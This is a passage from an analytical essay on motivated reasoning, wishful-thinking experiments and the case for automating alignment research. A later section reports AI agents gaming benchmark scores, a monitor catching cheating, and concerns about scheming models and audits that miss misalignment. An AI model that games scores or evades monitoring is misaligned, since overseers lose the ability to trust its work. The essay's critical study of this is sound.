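So Little's objection applies to the findings on evaluation, including the roughly 12% preference for congenial evidence that Herd used in his table of biases. Some or all of that preference could come from prior beliefs. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, make a similar point about the research on why Americans disagree about climate change. They think it is as consistent with people trying to be accurate as with people defending a conclusion.

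Little's proof is about how people respond to evidence once they have it, so it doesn't strictly cover findings on how they choose what to read, such as the nearly two-to-one preference for agreeable material behind Herd's table. Those findings are similarly ambiguous, though, because a person who thinks one newspaper is more reliable has an honest reason to buy it. But Little and Nunnari note that selective reading can bias someone's beliefs even if she treats everything she reads fairly, so an alignment researcher who reads only one side runs this risk whether or not wishful thinking led her to do it.

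In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, Little suggests why motives might affect judgements of evidence. He assumes that people have wishes about only a few core beliefs, and that they distort other beliefs to keep them all consistent. Ana has no feelings about whether automated audits are reliable, but she may come to trust or doubt them depending on whether they support her theory.

### Handing out the motive

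Researchers can separate motive from prior belief by creating a motive and assigning it at random, so that people with and without it start with the same beliefs on average. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola writes that scholars now mostly agree that they need to manipulate motives, but argues that nobody had yet done it cleanly.

Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) came fairly close to separating motive from prior belief. Real Democrats and Republicans differ in what they know as well as in what they want, so the researchers gave participants a team identity that they knew was meaningless. Participants still judged facts in their team's favour. Prior beliefs are a poor explanation for this, because nobody could have had earlier evidence about a team that had just been created. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to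 Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, the researchers concluded that differences in information don't fully explain partisan errors. However, participants lose nothing by saying they believe something nice about their team, so their answers may not reflect what they actually believe.

Little and Nunnari separated motive from prior belief by varying the order of information. An unbiased person who learns two things should reach the same conclusion whichever she learns first, but someone who wants to protect her party can dismiss an inconvenient argument only if she already knows which side her party is on. The researchers showed 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans six real ballot propositions, such as a 2024 proposal in Colorado to introduce ranked-choice voting for several offices. Every proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully present it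 as a Democratic or a Republican cause. They chose at random which party appeared to support it, whether participants read a reason for or against it, and which piece of information came first.

The patterns that looked like motivated reasoning could all have come from people who sincerely think that their own party tends to be right. Participants rated reasons that agreed with their existing view about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and an endorsement from their own party moved them more than twice as much as a good reason did. But the endorsement had no more effect when it came first. Estimates of the added effect of putting it first tended to be slightly negative, and were precise enough to rule out a large effect in the direction that motivated reasoning predicts. Participants also remembered the reasons that suited their party no better than other reasons.

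Little and Nunnari then ran a second experiment, without party labels, in which they randomly assigned participants to write an argument for or against a proposition. Everyone read four pieces of information, but some learned their side beforehand and others afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue for the proposition were about 7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than people assigned to argue against it. Among those who learned it beforehand, the gap was nearly 12 points. Babcock and colleagues had found a similar order effect in bargaining experiments in 1995.

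The gap of 7 points could come from the writing, since anyone who spends ten minutes defending a policy may come to see some merit in it. The extra 5 points are harder to explain without some bias in how people read. In an unplanned analysis, Little and Nunnari found that about half of the extra gap appeared while participants were still reading. Participants who knew their side were also especially likely to use the information that helped it. Their memory for helpful information was only slightly better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

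The negative result for parties has two limits. Little and Nunnari had to choose propositions that weren't already partisan causes, so they couldn't test the issues people feel most strongly about. Their method also can't detect a wish that acts only on the prior, as Ana's does, because such a wish wouldn't make the order matter. They think almost no experiment could detect one.

### News that should make no difference

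Little and Nunnari also describe a design by Thaler (2024) that removes the effect of priors by building each participant's prior into the question. Suppose he asks someone for a number that she thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. He then gives her a message of unknown reliability that the true answer is higher. By her own estimate, a reliable message and an unreliable one each had a 50% chance of reading "higher". The likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the message gives her no reason to change her mind about its reliability. Thaler found that people tended to trust messages that moved them towards what they wanted to believe. Differences in prior belief can't explain this, because the true answer was compared with each person's own estimate.

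Questions with a right answer also help separate motive from prior belief. Exley and Kessler (2024) found that people make mistakes in simple addition when the wrong total lets them hold a more pleasant belief. Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) found that people playing a game are better at seeing through another player's selective disclosure when taking it at face value would lead to an unwelcome conclusion.

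Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) found the same selective effort on the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people fail because they look for cards that would confirm the rule and overlook one that could refute it. Participants did much better when the rule was threatening, for example because it implied that they would die early. They were able to look for a counterexample, but were more likely to do so when they wanted to find one. Prior belief may also have contributed, since healthy people have grounds to doubt that they will die young.

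Another approach is to hide the result. Someone who rates a study's methods before she knows what it found can't mark it down for finding the wrong thing. Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, compared people who judged politically relevant science in full with people who judged it blinded. The paper's four studies had 4,010 participants in total. The title of Celniker (2022) states the main conclusion of his earlier work on the method, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*.

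However, blinding alone doesn't show that a bias comes from a wish. The reader in the example above, who was 80% confident in her theory, would also rate a study differently once she saw its result. A person can expect one result and hope for another, like the pessimist with two small daughters, so researchers have to ask about expectations and hopes separately to distinguish their effects.

### The threat of a shock

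*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence, from five experiments with 1,714 people. In one, run in a laboratory in Amsterdam, participants wore an electrode on one wrist. They saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On some trials a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds, and on others a right tilt did. Participants' answers had no effect on whether the shock came, only on whether they earned a cash bonus for being right, so their best strategy was to report the tilt as accurately as possible.

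Wishful thinkers should miss threatening patterns more often than harmless ones. Prior beliefs can't explain this difference, because each tilt was threatening on some trials and harmless on others for the same person. Engelmann and colleagues measured wishful thinking as accuracy on harmless patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones, in percentage points. They ran the later experiments online and used losses of money instead of shocks.

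| Experiment | People | Task | Threat | Bonus for accuracy | Wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | €1 or €20 | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one pattern | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | £0.10 or £8 | 16.5 points |
| 3 | 426 | General tilt of eight patterns | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 407 | More red or more blue among 100 dots | Loss of £1 | £0.05 or £10 | 8.5 points |
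| 5, as losses | 300 | Tilt of a pattern | Loss of £0.50 | £1 | About 14 points |
| 5, as gains | 300 | Tilt of a pattern | Missing a gain of £0.50 | £1 | About −5 points |

Across the first four experiments, people correctly identified 78.1% of the harmless patterns and 69.8% of the threatening ones. The 8.3-point difference includes the bias twice, because a tendency to answer "harmless" raises the first figure and lowers the second. If both kinds of pattern were equally common, people reported the threatening kind about 46% of the time instead of 50%. This modest shift varied a lot with the setting.

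Ambiguity affected the bias in all four experiments, because people who saw a pattern clearly could not easily believe it was something else. With shocks, the bias was about 2.5 points on easy and medium patterns, which was not statistically significant, and about 8 points on the hardest ones.

Engelmann and colleagues also tested the trade-off between comfort and accuracy that Brunnermeier and Parker proposed. In their version, the amount of wishful thinking is

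W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how much a person suffers from anticipating a shock or loss, q is the chance of a shock after a threatening pattern, Z is how bad the shock or loss would be, and M is the bonus for accuracy. The last term, λ, is the mental effort of self-deception, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. The formula implies that people will be more biased when they have more to lose and less biased when accuracy pays better.

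Neither effect appeared clearly in Experiment 2. Making the loss fifty times as large increased anxiety but raised wishful thinking by only 2.7 points, which wasn't statistically significant. Making the bonus eighty times as large left wishful thinking almost unchanged, at 17.0 points instead of 16.6. People had noticed the larger bonus, since they answered more slowly and reported concentrating more. On threatening patterns with the larger bonus, their bias cost them about £0.87 each in expected winnings, roughly what they usually earned in ten minutes.

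These results count against the comfort-and-accuracy model's prediction that, in alignment, an executive would be less biased than a junior researcher because her mistakes have worse consequences. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that self-deception is closer to an automatic process, effortless up to a limit that depends on how clear the evidence is and impossible beyond it. If so, higher stakes reduce bias only if they lead someone to get better evidence.

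Participants had up to 40 seconds, so they could count the dots. The 9% who always counted took 14.4 seconds on average and got 88% right, and they showed no significant wishful thinking. The 53% who never counted took 3.1 seconds and got 73% right. Among the 38% who counted sometimes, a larger bonus did reduce wishful thinking. A researcher who worries about her own bias can similarly check her judgment when there is an experiment to run, but not when the question is whether a method will work on a system that doesn't exist yet.

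Experiment 5 tested whether losses matter more than gains. Everyone expected to leave with about £8 from the patterns. Half the participants began with £16 and lost £0.50 at every threatening pattern, while the rest began with nothing and gained £0.50 at every favourable one. The group that faced losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The group that faced gains was slightly pessimistic, perhaps because some participants were hedging. Someone who reports that she missed out on a gain will at least earn the accuracy bonus if she is right. This pessimism was small and no longer significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, as one would expect if hedging explained it.

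People also differed fairly consistently in how wishful their thinking was. Their wishful thinking in one half of the trials correlated at around 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half. Most people leaned towards the answer they hoped for, but some leaned towards the one they feared.

### Where the effect fails to appear

Before these experiments, researchers had often looked for wishful thinking without finding it. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu called the effect "elusive". According to Engelmann and colleagues, a 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that wishes affected people's predictions but not their confidence or the probabilities they gave.

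The distinction between predicting an outcome and assigning it a probability matters for judging alignment theories. Suppose someone will win £10 if a coin lands heads. If she has to predict the result, she may well say "heads" while still putting the probability at exactly 50%. In that case her credence isn't biased. An alignment researcher who says that things will turn out fine may likewise be expressing a hope, and only her stated probability would show whether she believes it. Engelmann and colleagues found some evidence of a shift in belief. In their experiment with shocks, they paid people to give honest probabilities. The average credence that a threatening pattern had appeared was 48.6%, a statistically significant but tiny shift from the true rate of 50%.

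Economists have had mixed results too. Mayraz (2011) found wishful thinking about money, but Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) failed to replicate it and found pessimism instead. Coutts (2019) found wishful thinking in one task out of three. Barron (2021) tested whether people respond more to good news than to bad news about winning a prize, and found no difference. Critics of the well-known claim that people discount bad news about their future lives argue that ordinary Bayesian updating could produce the same results. Engelmann and colleagues think many of these experiments failed to find wishful thinking because they used gains. Their own comparison supports that explanation, but it is only one comparison and used small sums of money.

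Kahan's idea of motivated numeracy has also been disputed. He proposed that people who are good with numbers use their skill selectively, so they may be more biased than others on political questions. If he is right, alignment researchers' ability gives them little protection against bias. McKenna and Dunning (2024) tested the idea by giving 2,799 people numerical results from studies of gun control. In two of their three studies, people did reach the right conclusion more often when it suited their politics, but the researchers explained the bias differently from Kahan. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's updated political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking were consistently closer to the benchmark, with little sign that analytic thinking magnified political bias.

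Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, found that people with higher cognitive ability were better overall at telling true news from false, including when the truth contradicted their own position. On some topics, however, higher ability seemed to make motivated answers more common. They suspect that harder topics leave more room for motivated reasoning, which would make it a concern for alignment, a harder topic than most.

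The backfire effect, in which people who meet contrary evidence become more confident in their original view, has the weakest support of all. Some early experiments seemed to show it, but it turned out to be rare. People mostly move in the direction of the evidence, even on political questions that matter to them, and even when they rate the evidence as weak. *The Fairest Test*, a newsletter post, describes an attempt to make the effect as likely as possible by writing counterarguments to each participant's own deeply held views. Mild counterarguments made people less certain, and only vitriolic ones made them more certain, which may have been a reaction to the insults more than to the evidence.

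A natural experiment in Britain supports the same conclusion. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a national survey that happened to be under way when a video came out about Partygate, the scandal over government parties. Even the governing party's supporters rated the government lower afterwards. Onishi argues that partisans have less room for motivated reasoning when the misconduct is severe, the evidence is clear and responsibility is certain. Alignment researchers might respond similarly to an unmistakable failure, but most of the evidence they have to interpret is much less clear.

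### From a screen to a career

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and people who do online studies for pay. They judged tilted stripes, sums of money or ballot propositions that they would probably soon forget. None of them were experts judging a technical theory over years, and none had a career that depended on the answer.

Some laboratory results seem more likely than others to apply to how people judge alignment theories. For example, clearer evidence reduced wishful thinking in three different visual tasks, and Engelmann and colleagues note that other researchers have found the same for other kinds of motivated belief. This supports Herd's view that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence.

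The difference between losses and gains is harder to apply to alignment researchers, who can fear several things at once. Fear of a catastrophe should push them towards optimism, but fear for their reputation can push them either way. People in the experiments faced one threat at a time, so the results don't show which fear would have the stronger effect.

The arguing experiment may better reflect conditions in the alignment field. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time defending positions. Prominent optimists and pessimists about alignment also spend a lot of time defending theirs. But most of them chose their side, many because they already had evidence for it. The experiment avoided this complication by assigning sides at random, which nobody can do for people who have been arguing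 about AI for a decade.

Expertise could help or hurt a researcher's judgment. A researcher who knows a field can generate better evidence, as the dot counters did, and has usually met the best objections to her view, but she also has more material to defend it with. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI* gives Herd's estimate that confirmation bias makes everyone "a little to a lot overconfident" about alignment, and the experiments are compatible with either end of that range.

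The biggest unknown is how wishful thinking changes over time. In the sessions with shocks, which lasted a little over an hour, it was less than half as strong in the second half as in the first, though the difference could have been due to chance. It grew with repeated money losses in Experiment 3 and didn't change significantly in Experiments 2 and 4.

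## Arguments and a planning exercise on assuming that alignment is tractable

Some people who work on alignment come close to announcing that they would prefer an assumption to be true, unlike people in a laboratory who misread a threatening pattern as harmless. They say that if the assumption is false, everyone is doomed anyway, so they may as well assume it is true. The company researcher could defend her plan this way, by saying that if AI can't do alignment research, nobody will finish the work in time, so she will suppose that it can.

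Like a plan's tractability, the lack of an alternative can justify working on the plan but doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

### Assumptions that nobody counts

Yudkowsky's most practical objection, from 2022, was that someone who accepts the argument once will use it again at each new piece of bad news, usually without keeping count. He thought that if there were ever a good case for staking everything on an unlikely assumption, a person could do it only once.

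Suppose the researcher assumes that rival companies will be as careful as hers, that her methods will carry over to larger models, that those models won't learn to recognise tests, that capabilities will grow slowly enough for her to keep up, and that managers will stop a launch if she finds a problem. Each seems to her as likely as not. If the five are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so she is planning for a world that she would consider very unlikely if she multiplied the probabilities. She would have to write the assumptions down to work out whether the figure should be higher, as it would be if they tend to hold or fail together. It could reach 50% if a single fact settled all five.

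Yudkowsky also thought that people who make these assumptions misjudge what success would look like. If humanity survives, he expects it to be because some people kept an accurate picture of a bad situation and were ready when something unexpectedly went well. The specific lucky event a person is counting on is much less likely than a lucky event of some kind. Meanwhile, her plan takes resources from better work, and it may do damage because she can answer any criticism of it by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise.

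His last objection is weaker. He argued that in a new and dangerous field, a scheme that at first seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in practice, and even one that seemed certain to him might have a 50% chance. Plans in unfamiliar fields do tend to go worse than people expect, but he gave no record of past schemes to support such a large reduction. A pessimist who reduces every 40% to zero can dismiss any plan without examining it. The optimist's argument that the alternative is doom has the same flaw, since it can be used to keep any plan.

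### An honest bet on an easy world

The argument for assuming that alignment is tractable can still lead to the right plan if it is used only once and the probabilities are kept explicit. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy. One plan has a 50% chance of success if alignment is easy and none if it is hard. Another has a 2% chance if alignment is hard and, for simplicity, none if it is easy. Overall, the first plan has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance of success, and the second has a 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8% chance. Someone who can work on only one of them should choose the first, even though she is 90% sure that alignment is hard.

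She doesn't have to fool herself to make this choice. The easy-world plan is ahead at any credence above about 4%, so raising her 10% to 70% would make no difference to which of the two she should work on. It would make a difference to other decisions, such as whether to slow down. Suppose that a delay would cost something if alignment is easy, because a careless rival might get ahead, but would help if alignment is hard:

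| Choice | Success if alignment is easy | Success if alignment is hard | Overall, if "easy" has a 10% chance | Overall, if "easy" has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press on with the easy-world plan | 50% | 0% | 5% | 35% |
| Press on with the hard-world plan | 0% | 2% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Slow down first | 40% | 10% | 13% | 31% |

If the researcher's credence in the easy world is 10%, slowing down is by far the best choice. Pressing on with the easy-world plan becomes the better choice above 50%, though at 70% it still seems only slightly better. If the evidence supports 10% but her credence has drifted to 70%, she will advise her company to press on, and the real chance of success will be 5% instead of 13%. The figures for slowing down are invented. Someone who thinks a delay would mostly help careless rivals would choose different ones, but she would still need an honest credence for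 the calculation.

Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, defends this kind of bet with an example from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save her (her "outs") and plays so that she will win if she draws one, though she knows she probably won't. Ladish was replying to Yudkowsky's suggestion that people should aim to help humanity "die with dignity". He found the phrase demoralising but thought the strategy behind it was much the same as his own. He warned against relying on "comfortable improbabilities", but thought people could legitimately work on one thing that has to go right for humanity to survive, even if they doubt that the other necessary pieces will come together in time.

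These cases should be treated differently because assuming a condition that every plan needs can't change which plan is best. The condition's probability is a factor in every plan's chance of success. If only the researcher's own plan needs the condition, though, assuming it ignores the worlds in which other plans succeed. Suppose the hard-world plan had a 10% chance of success if alignment is hard, instead of the 2% in the example. It would then be the better choice, with an overall chance of 9% against 5%. A researcher who had assumed that alignment is easy would still be comparing 50% for the easy-world plan with zero for the hard-world plan.

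Several readers of Ladish's essay objected that a Magic player can often work out her outs, whereas nobody knows all of humanity's. One added that people usually just don't ask whether anyone has found, or ever will find, an approach they have missed, rather than explicitly deciding that nobody has or will.

That unspoken assumption can let pessimism serve a person's wishes. The argument depends on the claim that everyone is doomed otherwise, which the example represents as a 2% chance of success. If the true figure were 6%, the hard-world plan would have the better overall chance, 5.4% against 5%. A researcher attached to her plan can therefore protect it by deciding that everyone else's is hopeless, and she may sound realistic while doing so. The choice is also less stark for the field than for one person. With the original 2% figure, the chances add up to 6.8% if different people work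 on the two plans.

### Three researchers and a puzzle

The most direct evidence that people go from needing an assumption to believing it comes from an informal exercise. Raemon (2024) describes the exercise, which he ran while testing a planning workshop, in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*. Participants played Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which people normally learn how a level works by moving things around. He asked them to write a complete plan before making a move, give each step a probability, and try to solve the level on the first attempt. He recommended making two or three guesses about how anything unfamiliar worked.

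He first ran it individually with three fairly young alignment researchers. Two were new to the game and had finished a couple of early levels, and the third had played a little before. Each looked at a harder level for a while and said it seemed basically impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. Each gave that assumption a 70% chance, tried the plan and failed. They then moved to a second assumption, which they said they wouldn't have thought likely except that the level seemed unsolvable without it, and later to a third. They gave these 70% as well, except that one researcher went down to 60% on his second or third try. All nine predictions were wrong. Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and got similar results, with stated confidence of 90%.

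If a well-calibrated person gave 70% to nine unrelated claims, all nine would be false about once in 50,000 times (0.3⁹). But these claims were related, because someone who has misunderstood a level can fail three times for the same reason. In the extreme case, each person's three attempts count as one, and the chance is 0.3³, or about 3%. The effective sample is therefore closer to three claims than nine, but the researchers were still very probably overconfident.

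Raemon later ran the exercise with younger and more experienced people from AI safety, several of whom leaned towards pessimism, and he thought they did better overall. One solved the level at the first attempt. Another failed but had given an appropriately low estimate. A third, whom he calls Bob, made three attempts and gave each about a 50% chance. Bob had expected to be surprised but hadn't imagined the kinds of mistakes involved, and came away unsure whether long-term planning was possible at all. The account implies that all three attempts failed. A well-calibrated person giving those estimates would fail all three about one time in eight, so Bob's estimates may have been reasonable. The group could have done better because of its experience, its pessimism or luck, and the exercise was too small to show which.

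A reader of the post made a more important criticism, which is that the players knew the level had a solution. If a solution exists and every possible solution depends on some assumption, then that assumption is true. So the players had good reason to become more confident in something they had first found unlikely. Their mistake was thinking they had ruled out everything else. After two failures they had strong evidence that they were bad at ruling things out, which makes the third 70% estimate harder to excuse than the first.

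The same inference is weaker for alignment, because nobody knows that alignment can be solved within the time and resources available. Suppose someone is 70% sure that no approach will work unless her assumption is true. If she were solving a puzzle, this would support a credence of 70% in the assumption. If there is only a 50% chance that alignment has a workable solution, and the two judgements are independent, it supports a credence of only 35%.

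The exercise also doesn't show that wishful thinking was responsible. The players may have wanted to finish the level, or they may just have been overconfident, as people often are on hard and unfamiliar tasks. Raemon had no control condition that could separate these explanations. He could have asked other players, who had no stake in the plan, to rate the same assumptions, or told half the participants that some levels were impossible.

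Raemon lists some differences between puzzles and research. Puzzle designers deliberately mislead people, but puzzles are still mostly easier and clearer than real scientific problems, and players know when they have finished. While solving puzzles, he also noticed that a feeling of progress was a poor guide to how close he was to a solution. The parts of a level that were easy to move around were often irrelevant to the solution. In other games, he worked to gain 10 extra units of something, then reached a stage that required 100. On one physics problem, he tried several approaches, built models and felt productive, but got the wrong answer. His study partner mostly used thought experiments and got it right. Alignment researchers can have the same feeling of progress for years without seeing the answer. Raemon thinks this should worry theorists and policy specialists as much as people who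 run experiments on current models.

### Having AI do the alignment research

The plan to have AI do alignment research is a good test case because people often defend it by pointing to the lack of alternatives. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* calls it possibly the only solution on the table, but adds that this doesn't make it a good one.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues for the plan at length. He argues that safety will fall behind if AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on people, who are slow and few. He also argues that an AI system that does alignment research safely, and as well as the best people, should be easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Anyone able to build a safe superintelligence could also build the lesser system, and perhaps the lesser system could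 sometimes be built even when a safe superintelligence couldn't be built directly.

He then goes through the alternatives. Alignment may be easy enough to need only a small amount of human work, or AI may develop slowly enough for people to do a lot of it. Governments and companies could sustain a global pause, or even never build superintelligence. Or AI could help people emulate human brains on computers, which would provide fast researchers whose values are already human. He thinks it would be unwise to rely on any of these, but his list shows that other options exist. He also doesn't treat their weakness as a reason for confidence in the plan, and writes that humanity has "a real shot" at it and that failure is worryingly plausible.

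According to Carlsmith, at least five things have to go right. Research as good as that of the best human researchers has to be enough to solve the problem. AI has to become capable of such research before people lose control of it. People have to be able to tell good research from bad. The AI must not be scheming (secretly working towards its own aims), or people must get honest work from it anyway. And there must be enough time, data, computing power and staff. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the plan has a 33% chance of working. If each has a 90% chance, that rises to 59%.

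But some of these conditions can come true in more than one way. The AI may not scheme by default, researchers may be able to detect and prevent scheming, or they may get useful work out of a scheming AI by checking everything it does and restricting what it can do. If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the chance of at least one coming true would be 87.5%. As with Carlsmith's and Soares's lists, the answer depends heavily on how a person divides up the question.

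### What automated researchers have managed so far

In 2026, researchers on Anthropic's fellowship programme published three sets of experiments relevant to the plan, so people no longer had to judge it by argument alone. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that an AI agent had reduced several faults in language models with very little human help. These included political bias and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

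Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a more ambitious test. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a much weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

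Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks that they hadn't worked on. But when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, it brought no statistically significant improvement. The team tested only this method there, and only once. Some of the copies also gamed the score. One ignored the teacher and had the strong model always choose the most common answer to a maths problem, because that answer was usually right. Anthropic pointed out that it had deliberately chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, and denied that the results made its models general-purpose alignment scientists.

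In the largest study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, received a score and tried again. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

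Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in technical AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the researchers' best for all seven faults. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

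The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, though, and the agents' result was the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. A hurried reader of Anthropic's summary of the study could still come away with too favourable an impression of the agents. A chart there compares 85% of the deception gap closed by automated researchers with 20% closed by human ones, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic reports that Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

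The check for side effects was also fairly loose. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed because the check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

The experiment closest to the company researcher's plan used a weaker model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. This result counts in the plan's favour after the disappointing trial on Sonnet 4 in April, though the task was different.

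The 65% score also doesn't demonstrate that models can align their successors, because Sonnet 5 was optimising its results on the automated audit that produced the score, and audits can miss things. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic later admitted that its auditing before release hadn't revealed misalignment that severe, and it has since added tests for those behaviours.

Cheating was uncommon in the August study and mostly crude. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had run the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as its best. But the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

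### Work that nobody can score

The company researcher should change her mind more or less in response to these results depending on which theory she is testing. Suppose she gives a 30% probability to the theory that AI can repair measurable faults in today's models. She thinks that results like these are 95% likely if the theory is true and 20% likely if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 4.75, so her credence rises to 67%.

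Now suppose she gives 30% to the theory her plan depends on, that AI can do the research needed to align systems far more capable than people. She might still think the results 95% likely if the theory is true, but they would be perhaps 80% likely if it is false, since an AI could be good at raising scores and bad at everything else. The ratio is then only 1.19, and her credence rises to 34%. If she hears that automated alignment research works and raises her credence in both theories to 67%, she makes much the same mistake as someone who gives 70% to an assumption because her plan needs it.

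Her counterpart at the non-profit has to update too. If he had planned to treat failure on these tasks as evidence against automation, he must treat success as some evidence for it. With the same figures and a starting credence of 30%, failure would have lowered his credence to about 10%, so success should raise it to 34%. Success changes his credence less than failure would have because he should have expected success either way. A pessimist who calls each task easy as soon as an AI manages it would never have to update.

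In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give the fullest account of why the plan's theory could be false while the experiments succeed. They argue that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model was safe even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in systematic ways, such as deciding how much a test on a weaker model shows about a stronger one. If developers train an AI on human approval for such tasks, the remaining mistakes will be the ones that reviewers don't notice. The AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to a model that it is being tested.

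Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people will combine the evidence. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds that the next model is safe, and ten automated studies each double those odds. If the studies are independent, they multiply her odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which leaves a 0.1% chance that the model is dangerous. But suppose they all rely on one assumption about how models work, which has an 80% chance of being right, and they provide no evidence about safety if it is wrong. If the results don't change that 80%, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 10%, a hundred times higher. This could happen even if each study, taken alone, were correct. Human research has this problem too, but copies of one AI system share their training and could produce far more studies than anyone could compare.

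Carlsmith is more hopeful about this part of the plan. He agrees that people are bad at evaluating research they can neither test nor prove, but he thinks that automating the testable kind would help them improve. AI agents could run huge numbers of experiments on how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones, using only tasks that people can check. Researchers could then use the results to predict how far to trust a model on work that nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues consider a similar approach and argue that this last step still needs something nobody has yet, either a way to judge the uncheckable work or a theory of generalisation good enough to make judging it unnecessary.

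The August study doesn't settle this disagreement. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason for choosing faults that a benchmark can score, and say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Other experiments could be more informative. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the records of research projects that finished after the agents' training data ended and whose outcomes people already know. They also suggest having one team plant errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. Good results on these tests would be much harder to explain if the plan's theory were false.

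Until someone runs them, the shortage of alternatives will remain a large part of the case for the plan, and that shortage depends partly on what people believe. Carlsmith doubts that a long global pause is achievable, but he thinks restraint would matter even if automation succeeded, because the automated researchers would need time to do their work. Whether companies and governments can agree on a pause depends on how many of their people think one is needed. If those people gave the plan a 70% chance because they saw no other hope, fewer of them will push for a pause, and the plan will look even more like the only option.

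## Evidence on organizational incentives

The company researcher and her counterpart at the non-profit both work for organisations with a stake in whether her plan succeeds. There don't seem to be any controlled experiments on how jobs like theirs affect people's beliefs about alignment. But researchers have measured the effect of similar stakes on litigants, lawyers, auditors and drug trials, and the results suggest what to look for at AI companies and the groups that criticise them.

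### Half an hour on one side

In 1993, Loewenstein, Babcock and colleagues paired students as plaintiff and defendant in a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony and had half an hour to agree on a settlement. If they failed, the defendant had to pay $30,560, the amount a judge had awarded after reading the same material. The students didn't know this figure. Before bargaining, each privately guessed the award and wrote down what would be a fair settlement. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were $14,527 higher than the defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were $17,709 higher, according to McAdams's (1998) review of experiments in law and economics.

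In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), the same researchers varied when the students learned their roles. McAdams reports that 72% of pairs settled when they knew their roles before reading the testimony, and 94% when they found out afterwards. In the second group, the two sides' guesses no longer differed. Autor explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) that the design relies on people finding it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. If the same is true of alignment, a researcher who studied the arguments before being hired should be less biased than one who learned the field on the job.

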